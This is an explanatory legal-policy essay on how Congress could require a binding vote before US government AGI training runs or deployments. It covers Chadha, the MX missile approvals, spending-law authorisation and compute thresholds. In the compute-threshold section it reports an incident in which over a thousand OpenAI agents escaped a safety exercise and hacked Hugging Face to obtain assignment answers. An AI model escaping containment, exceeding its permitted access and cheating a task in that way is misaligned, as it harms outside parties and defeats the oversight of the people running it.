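# A Binding Congressional Veto over Government AGI Training and Deployment: How the Statute Could Be Written

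## What is being proposed, and for what kind of project

A binding congressional veto over government AGI would be a federal statute that bars the US government from training or deploying certain AI systems until Congress votes to approve. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The statute would cover AI development that the federal government owns, directs or controls, whether in its own laboratories or through contractors. A project would need one joint resolution of approval before it trains a system above a threshold set in the statute, and another before anyone uses the finished system. A joint resolution becomes law when the House and Senate both pass it and the President signs it, or when two-thirds of each house vote to override the President's veto.

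A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model text, images or practice problems, scores the results, and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the next attempt scores a little better. The largest runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers measure their size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Deployment is any use of the trained model. It includes public release, but also uses that outsiders never see, such as when an agency gives the model to intelligence analysts or has it write the code for its successor.

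There is no agreed legal test for AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). "Superintelligence" usually means a system that goes beyond AGI, but the word is now used loosely. That month, President Trump said he would use it for AI in general because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

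### The legislative veto and *INS v. Chadha*

"Veto" has an older and narrower meaning in this part of American law. A legislative veto is a power of one or both houses of Congress to cancel an executive action without passing a law. Congress wrote such powers into nearly 200 statutes from 1932 onwards. The arrangement appealed to both sides because the executive received broad authority and Congress kept a quick way to overrule particular uses of it.

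The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation on grounds of hardship. The Immigration and Nationality Act let either house of Congress overturn a suspension by simple resolution. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote. Seven of the nine justices found this unconstitutional. Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion reasoned that the House had legislated, because it had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Article I of the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and then go to the President to sign or veto. Justice White, dissenting, warned that Congress would now have to choose between withholding authority from the executive and granting it with no check. Within weeks the Court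 also affirmed a ruling against a veto that required the votes of both houses, so even a two-house veto is invalid if it bypasses the President.

Congress therefore cannot authorise a government AGI project and reserve the right to halt it by resolution. It can still write either of two kinds of statute. Under the first, the project goes ahead unless Congress enacts a disapproval resolution as law. A President who wants the project will veto that resolution, and opponents then need two-thirds of both houses. Under the second, which lawyers would call an approval requirement, the statute bans the project until a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Supporters then have to find the votes, and either house can block the project by doing nothing. The proposal is of the second kind, so it is a veto only in the loose sense that Congress can refuse approval. The ban itself would also have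 to become law, either signed by a President whose powers it limits or passed over a veto by two-thirds of each house.

### Forms a government-run project could take

The most direct form of government AGI project is a programme at the national laboratories, the Department of Energy's research sites, some of which design nuclear weapons. The federal government would pay for the chips and set the secrecy rules. Even there, government and business are not clearly separate, because private companies and universities manage 16 of the department's 17 laboratories under contract.

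In a contractor-run project, the government would set the goal and pay, and an AI company would train the model in its own data centers with its own staff. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was partly contractor-run. The University of California managed Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford. A modern version could be much less visible than a new laboratory, since the company would already own the buildings and employ the researchers.

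Nationalisation means that the state takes over a company, either by acquiring its shares or by taking command of its operations. The state can run a company that shareholders still own, as the Wilson administration did with US railroads under a wartime statute from December 1917 until 1920.

The mildest form is an equity stake. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and took no seat on its board. A passive stake like this probably would not turn a company's training runs into government runs. A right to choose what the company trains, or to use the model first, would come much closer to doing so, whatever the size of the stake. A statute based only on ownership would not cover contractors or commandeered companies, so the definition used here includes direction and control.

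### US policy in late 2026

No public document commits the government to building AGI itself, but several programmes contain pieces of such a project. An executive order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to link its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and train models for research. Its declared purpose is scientific discovery, but the chips, secure sites and cleared staff would serve a more ambitious project equally well. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a public six-page memorandum and a classified annex sent separately. Readers without a security clearance cannot tell what the annex orders.

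The administration has relied on voluntary commitments from the companies, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. President Trump announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", in October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. Neither the accord nor the task force gives Congress a vote.

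Public ownership of AI companies has some unexpected supporters. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: "You make them a partnership in this revolution." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted how close this came to the position of Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. Two weeks later, Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, presents the bill as a way to take control of the technology from "Big Tech oligarchs".

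Fewer people openly advocate full nationalisation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI and data-center companies. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, in the text on congress.wiki, would have officials study "potential nationalization" among other ways to manage superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a crash programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), saying that rival states would see an American one as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. That objection applies to any openly declared race, including one that private companies run with federal money, but the intention would be hardest to deny in a state project.

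### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported that Congress had dozens of AI bills, some that would help the industry and others that would regulate it. The most restrictive of the prominent bills is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23, 2026.

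The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that preceded the introduced text, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers call a system that merely matches human performance AGI. Press accounts of the introduced version mention only systems that exceed human performance, so the threshold seems to have risen within three weeks.

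The pause would cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reported that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

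Another clause forbids any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to deceive humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that the clause would outlaw products already on sale, because the sponsors credit current models with automating research in their own press release. The objection is sound on the quoted wording. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses act first, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) judged its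 passage unlikely.

The first difficulty is that the bill may not apply to a government-run project at all. As Reason describes it, the bill's central prohibition is that no "person" may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait. The sponsors' summary uses "person or entity" and does not specify whether the ban covers federal agencies. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless text or context shows otherwise. But in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a ban on wiretapping by any "person" also bound federal agents. Unless the bill's definitions explicitly mention agencies, courts would have to decide whether it covers them, and the presumption would favor the government. A contractor is in a weaker position, because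 a company is plainly a person. A training run that is lawful in a building operated by civil servants might therefore be a crime in a company's data center.

The second difficulty, which would remain even if the bill named every agency, is that permission would come from a department whose secretary the President appoints and can dismiss. That is a real check on a private company, but if the President wants a government AGI, the official who must approve it is a subordinate. Requiring approval before *public* deployment would also do little about a system the government intends to keep secret, although the ban on precursor traits extends to internal use.

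Another bill from the same year is closer to an approval requirement, though it covers buildings. U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress enacts AI safeguards. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause requiring that the later law be one that "expressly terminates the moratorium". This is a simple form of the mechanism, a ban that only a new law can lift. The bill would halt all new AI data centers and later allow them all at once, whereas under an approval requirement each run would need its own decision.

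The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte, is milder. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from his office lists definitions for "frontier developer" and "independent verification organization", and places the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, in the bill's opening title. As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these measures makes a government training run wait for a vote of Congress. Dozens of other bills are pending, so a member may have proposed such a requirement.

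### The case for a vote, and the case against

The main argument for a vote is that it would make it harder for a few officials to use AGI to seize or keep power. A leader who wants to rig an election or turn the army on opponents needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk to the press. AGI could do much of those people's work, so officials who controlled the most capable system, and had secretly trained it to obey them, would no longer need that cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this danger. Review inside the executive branch offers little protection when the same officials direct the reviewers. A compulsory vote would require them to tell Congress about the system before it exists and to win a majority in each house. The vote would protect less when the President's party holds both houses comfortably,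 but opposition members would still learn of the project if the secrecy rules let them take part.

The main argument against a veto is that Congress would be slow and would decide badly. Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that is right, the country could lose its lead during a few months of hearings. Congress has passed little AI legislation, and the report in Fortune describes lawmakers struggling to agree on rules far less sweeping than a ban. Few members could judge the technical evidence for a training run, and fewer still if they had to study it in a secure room without their usual staff. They might block a safe project or approve a dangerous one. How much harm the delay would do depends on how close the nearest rival is. In the same remarks, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and a lead of that size would leave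 time for a vote.

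## A prohibition that only a new law can lift

The approval requirement would apply to a covered run (a training run above the statute's threshold) and a covered deployment (a use of a trained model that crosses the threshold). An official who went ahead with either before a joint resolution approving it became law would violate the statute, whatever the President had ordered and however long the request had been before Congress.

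### Who can say no

Even if the President wants a training run, both houses must vote to lift the ban. With every seat filled and every member voting, that takes 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators, or 50 senators and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. Opponents need to win in only one house. They may not need a vote at all, since the ban stays in force if a committee never takes up the resolution or the leaders never schedule it. Ending debate in the Senate ordinarily takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could hold up an approval unless the statute contained an expedited procedure, which would limit debate and force a vote by a deadline.

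Under a disapproval resolution, the same majorities achieve much less, because opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the President's veto. The President can sustain the veto with 146 representatives or 34 senators, so a training run would still be lawful even if 289 representatives and all 100 senators opposed it. Congress reviews arms sales this way and has never blocked one by a disapproval resolution. In 2019, both houses passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate did not override any of the vetoes.

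Congress also uses two weaker arrangements. A report-and-wait rule lets an agency act once it has reported its plans and a set period has passed. *Public Law 99-145* (1985), for example, barred the Army from buying more Sergeant York anti-aircraft guns until 30 days after its last report, among other conditions. A committee sign-off rule requires an agency to get the agreement of particular congressional committees. Since *Chadha*, no court would enforce such a rule, but agencies often comply because the same committees control their budgets.

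### The MX missile

Congress came closest to the proposed mechanism in the 1980s, with the MX, an intercontinental nuclear missile with ten warheads. The Air Force struggled to decide where to put it, because Soviet missiles could probably destroy it in a fixed silo, and each administration proposed a different "basing mode". In *Public Law 97-377* (1982), Congress withheld the money for full-scale development of a basing mode until both houses approved by concurrent resolution, a measure that the President does not sign. Besides restricting spending, the law banned an act, providing that "no initial flight test of the MX missile may be conducted" until both houses had agreed.

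The House voted 239 to 186 to release the MX money on May 24, 1983, according to *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* in Voteview's database of congressional votes. The Senate followed a day later by 59 to 39, and the news agency NZPA reported the sum as $625 million in *Senate passes MX cash vote*. The missile's first test flight took place on June 17, and the Supreme Court decided *Chadha* on June 23. Congress had used its concurrent resolution to permit something, whereas the House in Chadha's case had cancelled something, but the majority's reasoning covers both, because a vote that ends a statutory ban changes the law, and the President had no part in it.

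When the MX came up again, Congress used joint resolutions. Opponents had nearly stopped the missile outright in May 1984, when the House rejected a moratorium on buying it by 218 to 212. The compromise became section 110 of the defence authorisation for the next year, *Public Law 98-525* (1984). It set aside $2.5 billion for the programme. Of that, the Air Force could spend $1 billion at once, on deploying the 21 missiles Congress had already funded, on spare parts, and on parts and materials that take a long time to make. It could spend nothing on additional operational missiles "unless" three things happened:

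- the President sent Congress a report after March 1, 1985, stating that more missiles served national security and fitted US arms control policy;
- a joint resolution approving the spending became law;
- a second joint resolution, under the separate law that appropriates defence money, approved the same spending again.

Section 110 also set the wording of the first resolution, so it could not include conditions or unrelated additions. Each armed services committee had 15 days to act on the resolution before it went to the floor anyway. Debate could last ten hours at most, and nobody could offer an amendment.

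Reagan sent the report and asked for 21 more missiles, at a cost of $1.5 billion. The Senate approved the first resolution by 55 to 45 on March 19, 1985, and voted again the next day. The House approved the first resolution by 219 to 213 on March 26, according to Voteview, and the second by 217 to 210 on March 28. If three supporters had switched sides on the first House vote, the resolution would have failed in a tie. If opponents had instead needed to pass a disapproval resolution to stop the missiles, the same 213 votes would have been 75 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

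Because the margin was close, the White House had to lobby for votes. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45* that nearly all the undecided senators received a call from Reagan and visits from cabinet members. Republican sources said undecided Republicans were also told that the President would not campaign for them if they voted no. Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, thought the money would probably have been lost without this effort.

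Reagan could also choose when to start the process, because Section 110 set only the earliest date for the report. The White House chose the opening weeks of arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva and argued that a refusal would undercut the American negotiators. Several Democrats who disliked the missile voted for it for that reason. In *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985), the same newspaper reported that Reagan had flown his chief negotiator home to lobby the House. Speaker Tip O'Neill, who led the opposition, believed that the visit persuaded half a dozen Democrats and decided the final vote. A President who wanted approval for a training run could likewise submit the request in the week that a Chinese company released an impressive model.

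Even after the approval, the Senate voted 78 to 20 in May 1985 to limit deployment to 50 missiles. That was half the number Reagan wanted, as Time reported, and the White House accepted the limit because it expected to lose. Public Law 99-145 then allowed only 12 more missiles for the following year, when the administration had asked for 48. Congress could do this because the Air Force bought the MX in yearly batches and needed new money for each. Congress has much less leverage over a trained AI model, because most of the expense comes before the model exists, and afterwards an agency can copy the file and run it on computers it already owns.

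Congress sometimes refuses. In October 1984 it put a similar condition on aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the following April the House voted the aid down. But both cases concerned spending on programmes that newspapers had covered for years, whereas an AGI project might be secret.

### An illustrative bill

The bill below is the author's own illustration, and no member of Congress has introduced it. Clauses (a) and (b) are written out in full, while the rest are only descriptions of what each clause must contain.

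> (a) PROHIBITION. Neither the President nor any officer, employee or agency of the United States, nor any contractor or other person acting for an agency or under its direction or control, may begin or continue a covered run or a covered deployment unless a joint resolution approving that run or deployment under clause (b) has become law. No officer or employee may obligate or spend federal funds on a run or deployment that this clause forbids.
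>
> (b) APPROVAL. (1) In this Act, "joint resolution" means only a joint resolution that a member introduces after Congress receives the submission under clause (d), and whose whole text after the resolving clause is: "That Congress approves the [training run] [deployment] described in submission number \_\_, within the limits stated in that submission."
>
> (2) A joint resolution may approve one run or one deployment. Approval of a run permits no use of the resulting model except the testing needed to prepare a submission for its deployment.
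>
> (3) Approval of a run lapses if the run does not begin within one year, or if it exceeds the limits stated in the submission. Approval of a deployment lapses after two years.
>
> (4) No other law, including a law that provides money, approves a covered run or covered deployment unless it identifies the run or deployment and states that it gives approval under this clause.
>
> (c) THRESHOLDS. This clause defines which training runs and which uses of a model the Act covers.
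>
> (d) CLASSIFIED SUBMISSION. This clause specifies what the President must send to Congress and who may read it.
>
> (e) TIMETABLE. This clause sets when committees and each house must act.
>
> (f) EMERGENCIES. This clause specifies whether anything may go ahead before a vote, and for how long.
>
> (g) ENFORCEMENT. This clause specifies what happens to those who break clause (a) and who may take them to court.

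Clause (a) bans both the act itself, as the flight-test sentence of 1982 did, and spending on it. Section 110 restricted only money, which was enough for a missile that the Air Force had to buy. Restricting only money would not be enough for AGI, because a company might train the model at its own expense in return for later contracts, or a laboratory might use chips it bought years earlier for weather forecasting. The ban on spending is still useful because government accountants and contracting officers deal with such limits every day, and many would refuse to sign for a payment that a statute forbids.

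The clause names the President because courts do not assume that general words include the office. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President was not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act because Congress had not expressly included the office. The words "or continue" cover a run that starts below the computing threshold and later crosses it. Without them, officials could deliberately start small and claim that they never began a covered run.

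Clause (a) does not stop the government from buying chips, collecting data and hiring staff before it asks for a vote. The MX law similarly released $1 billion for parts and for keeping contractors in business, and by March 1985 a production line was waiting. Members voting on a training run would hear that billions of dollars were already committed and that idle chips lose value every month. A stricter clause could ban these preparations too, but the same chips and staff serve ordinary research, and a court would have trouble telling which purpose they were for.

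Section 110 is also the model for the fixed wording in clause (b)(1) and for its rule that the submission comes first. Because the text is fixed, members vote only on the run and cannot attach safety conditions of their own. A majority that wants a smaller run or an outside inspector must either bargain before the submission arrives or reject the request and wait for the President to send a better one.

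Congress had to pass two resolutions approving the same purchase of MX missiles, whereas the illustrative bill requires one vote on training and another on deployment. Members have to rely on predictions when they vote on training, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. They can use test results when they vote on deployment, so clause (b)(2) has to permit testing before that vote. Testing is itself a use of the model and carries some risk if the model is very capable.

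Clause (b)(3) limits each approval to two years because of what happened after approval in 1985. If an approval had no end date and Congress regretted its vote, it would have to pass a new law to stop the deployment, and the President could veto that law. With an end date, the President must win a new majority in each house every two years. The renewal is a weaker check than the original vote, because by then agencies may depend on the system for daily work, and a vote to switch it off would be hard to win.

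### Approval by way of a spending bill

Clause (b)(4) tries to prevent a President from treating a law as approval when the law never mentions approval. Congress passes spending bills every year, some over a thousand pages long, and one of them might contain money for the AGI project. Government lawyers could then argue, almost exactly as they did about a war, that Congress had approved the run by paying for it.

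The War Powers Resolution of 1973 works like an approval requirement that takes effect after a delay. If the President sends forces into combat without a declaration of war, section 5(b) requires the fighting to end after 60 days, or up to 90 if the forces need longer to withdraw safely, unless Congress has authorised it. Section 8(a) bars inferring that authority from a spending law unless the law specifically authorises the fighting and states that it does so under the Resolution. Its drafters had in mind the Vietnam War, during which courts treated years of military funding as consent.

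On March 24, 1999, US and other NATO aircraft began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised military action was due to expire on May 25. On April 28 the House voted against declaring war and against ordering a withdrawal, and a resolution to authorise the air strikes failed on a 213 to 213 tie. Three weeks later Congress passed an emergency spending law with more than $5 billion for the operation, and President Clinton signed it on May 21. The law did not mention the War Powers Resolution, and the bombing continued until June 10.

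The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, had told the Attorney General in May 1999 that the Kosovo funding amounted to authorisation. It explained why in *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000). The Office argued that the Constitution allows Congress to approve a war through a spending law, and that the Congress of 1973 could not take that power away from the Congress of 1999. Section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution would be unconstitutional if it did so, and the Office therefore read it as a "background principle" for interpreting later laws. On this reading, an ambiguous spending law's silence about the Resolution suggests that Congress did not mean to authorise anything, but the later law prevails if Congress clearly meant to authorise the fighting.

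They found clear intent because the President had asked for money for this operation and Congress had provided it, after debates in which members repeatedly mentioned the 60-day limit. The law also named Operation Allied Force, the NATO air campaign, and required a report within 30 days on further deployments up to the end of September. Such a report would make little sense if the bombing had to stop on May 25.

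The conclusion is open to doubt. A federal district judge, Paul Friedman, remarked in the same year that the spending law was not an authorisation within the meaning of the Resolution. He said this only in a footnote, because he dismissed the case on other grounds, and no court has ruled on the point. Judges in a Vietnam case, *Mitchell v. Laird* (1973), had also warned that a member may vote for war money out of concern for soldiers already in danger. A member who votes money for a named AGI project has no troops to protect, so the vote would be stronger evidence of approval than it was for Kosovo.

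Whether a spending law counted as approval would depend largely on how it described the money. If it provided $8 billion "for the training run described in the President's request of March 3" and said nothing more, the money could serve no other purpose, and lawyers who followed the Kosovo opinion would call this approval, whatever clause (b)(4) required. If the law provided $8 billion for "high-performance computing", the chips bought with it could do many other things, and clause (b)(4) should prevent the law from counting as approval of the project.

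Secrecy also weakens the government's argument that Congress authorised a programme by funding it. The Kosovo opinion relies on the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who wrote that funding counts as authorisation if the programme was "conspicuous", but not if Congress had no reason to know what it was paying for. If only a few committee members read about a training run in a classified annex, a secret document that accompanies a public bill, it is hard to say that Congress as a whole meant to approve the run.

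The best precedent on the other side is *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), in which the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbade federal agencies to destroy the habitat of a protected species, and the dam would have destroyed that of a fish called the snail darter. Congress had kept funding the dam, and its appropriations committees had written in their reports that they wanted it completed. But the money had come in a lump sum for the whole agency, the committees' reports were not law, and the justices would not assume that Congress had repealed a statute by funding a project that violated it. The Kosovo law, by contrast, named the operation in its own text. Most funding for a secret AGI project would probably look more like Tellico's, unless the public law gave the secret annex legal force.

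Congress could reduce the risk further by repeating the ban in every annual defence spending law. The 1971 restriction on ground troops in Cambodia applied to money provided under "this or any other Act", and a similar sentence would cover the AGI project. A President could hardly claim that the newest law had approved a run if the same law forbade it. However, the ban's supporters would have to get that sentence passed again each year, and if they failed, the project's lawyers might point to its absence.

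### Requiring express words

The broader difficulty is that Congress cannot bind its successors. A later Congress can repeal the whole Act or exempt a single training run from it. The only doubt is how explicitly the later law must say that it does so.

The Supreme Court has considered laws much like clause (b)(4). Under one old statute, repealing a criminal law did not cancel penalties already incurred unless the repealing law "shall so expressly provide". In *Great Northern Railway v. United States* (1908), the Court held that this rule had only the force of an ordinary statute, so a later law could override it either expressly or "by necessary implication". The railway still lost, because the later law did not contradict the rule clearly enough. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), by contrast, the Court found the later law clear enough. The Administrative Procedure Act allowed later laws to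 depart from its hearing rules only if they did so expressly. Congress then wrote a detailed procedure for deportation cases, and the Court accepted it as an exception, refusing to require "magical passwords".

Lower courts have given weight to such clauses. A 1980 settlement of Indian land claims in Maine provided that, in certain circumstances, later federal laws for the benefit of Indians would not apply there unless Congress specifically extended them to the state. Congress passed a law on tribal gambling in 1988 that did not mention Maine, and in *Passamaquoddy Tribe v. Maine* (1996) a federal appeals court held that it did not apply there. The judges described the clause as an aid to interpretation that binds later Congresses "only to the extent that they choose to be bound".

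An express-words clause is therefore a strong presumption. Vague funding or a general grant of power, such as a law directing the Secretary of Energy to "maintain American leadership in AI", should not be enough to lift the prohibition. But a law requiring a named laboratory to carry out a particular run by a particular date would override the prohibition for that run, even if the law didn't mention clause (b).

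The same is true of Senator Sanders's bill to halt data-center construction, S. 4214. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), building could not resume until Congress enacted laws that "ensure" a long list of results, among them federal review of AI products before release, shared economic gains and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

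The list of results is the weaker half. If a later Congress ended the moratorium in plain words but did little about electricity bills, an opponent might sue, arguing that the first condition remained unmet. A court would almost certainly follow the newer law, but builders could spend months waiting for the ruling. Requiring an express ending is more useful because anyone can check whether the words are there. Clause (b) of the illustrative bill keeps that requirement and omits any list of results. Members may still demand any safeguards they like before they vote yes, but a court would not have to decide afterwards whether those safeguards were good enough.

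Congress can pass an express exemption without thinking about it. A year after the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered a spending-bill amendment exempting the dam from the Endangered Species Act and every other law. The House accepted it in less than a minute, in a nearly empty chamber, without hearing it read. President Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and the agency finished the dam.

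## Which training runs and deployments would need a vote

Clause (a) forbids covered runs and covered deployments, and clause (c) must define them. If the threshold is too high, a laboratory could build AGI without reaching it. If it is too low, members of Congress would have to vote on weather models and tax-office chatbots, and would soon approve requests without reading them.

### Reaching contractors

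The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require AI developers to submit advanced systems for government testing. It applies to a "person" who builds such a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A national laboratory that trains a model for its own department is probably not a "person", because courts usually presume that the word excludes the government, and it may not be engaged in commerce either. The bill would therefore likely not cover the most direct form of government AGI project.

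Clause (a) of the illustrative bill names agencies and contractors, and also anyone under an agency's "direction or control". Courts can read such words narrowly. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), private doctors had studied diabetes drugs with about $15 million in federal grants, and critics of the study requested the raw data under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court refused. It reasoned that a grant does not make its recipient part of the government without "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". An AI company that took billions from the Pentagon but kept its own managers could make the same argument, so clause (c) begins with facts that a court can check:

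> (c) THRESHOLDS. (1) For clause (a), a person acts for an agency, or under its direction or control, if an agency does any of the following for the training run or use in question:
>
> (A) pays for it, except by buying a service on terms open to other customers;
>
> (B) orders it, under the Defense Production Act or any other power;
>
> (C) supplies computers or classified data for it; or
>
> (D) holds a right to choose what the person trains, or to use the model before other customers do, except to test its safety.

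The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts ahead of other work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a President might use it to concentrate chips and companies in one project without formally nationalising any company, although lawyers dispute how far the power extends.

The exceptions protect ordinary dealings, so agencies can still buy the same chatbots as everyone else. AI companies can also keep giving the Commerce Department early access to new models for safety tests, which they would probably stop doing if it made their own training count as a government run. The definition also excludes training that a company does entirely on its own account, which gives officials a reason to leave the work to private laboratories.

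### Why "AGI" is a poor trigger

If the statute required a vote before the government builds AGI but didn't define the term, a judge would have no test for deciding which models it covered. Suppose such a law had been in force when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and a national laboratory had been about to train a model of similar strength. Opponents would have quoted OpenAI's president, who had said that Astra might qualify as AGI, and government lawyers would have listed the jobs that Astra still did badly.

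Companies would also have reason to call a model AGI to attract customers and investors, while officials who want to avoid a vote would have reason to say it falls short. Microsoft and OpenAI had this problem in a contract, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so.

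A panel would need a finished model to examine, so its answer would still come too late for a vote on training. S. 2938 has a long definition of "artificial superintelligence" that includes the ability to match or exceed people across most tasks, but the bill uses it only to tell officials what to study. A developer's legal duties under the bill depend on how many computing operations are used to train the model.

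### Counting operations

S. 2938 sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure to decide which companies had to report their training plans, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use this figure.

Its main advantage is that a laboratory knows roughly how much computing a run will need before it starts. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total as

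operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 33 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. An auditor can check the claim against the hardware. A leading AI chip of 2024 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take 29 days.

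The 10^26 figure has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with many fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish also said that a rule based on 10^26 alone had missed the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise in that incident and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

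The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out. But the count includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the low totals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If Kaplan is right, a government could build AGI without crossing the threshold in S. 2938.

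Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, the same figure as in the Sanders pause. The illustrative bill adopts it. Most scientific work would fall below this threshold. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, used about 10^24 operations. A weather model above the threshold would need a pointless vote, but an exemption for "scientific" models would be easy to abuse, because a general-purpose model can also do science.

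### Adjusting for better algorithms

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls this improvement software efficiency. Effective compute is the actual number of operations multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a base year.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 10^27 operations today would need a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^26. Five weeks later it would need fewer than 10^26, and S. 2938 would no longer cover it, although the model would be just as capable.

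The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Its data end in 2023, and the rate is probably higher now. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger runs may explain part of that acceleration, so it does not give a new efficiency rate. If the yearly gain were tenfold, matching the performance of the 10^27 run would take only 10^25 two years later.

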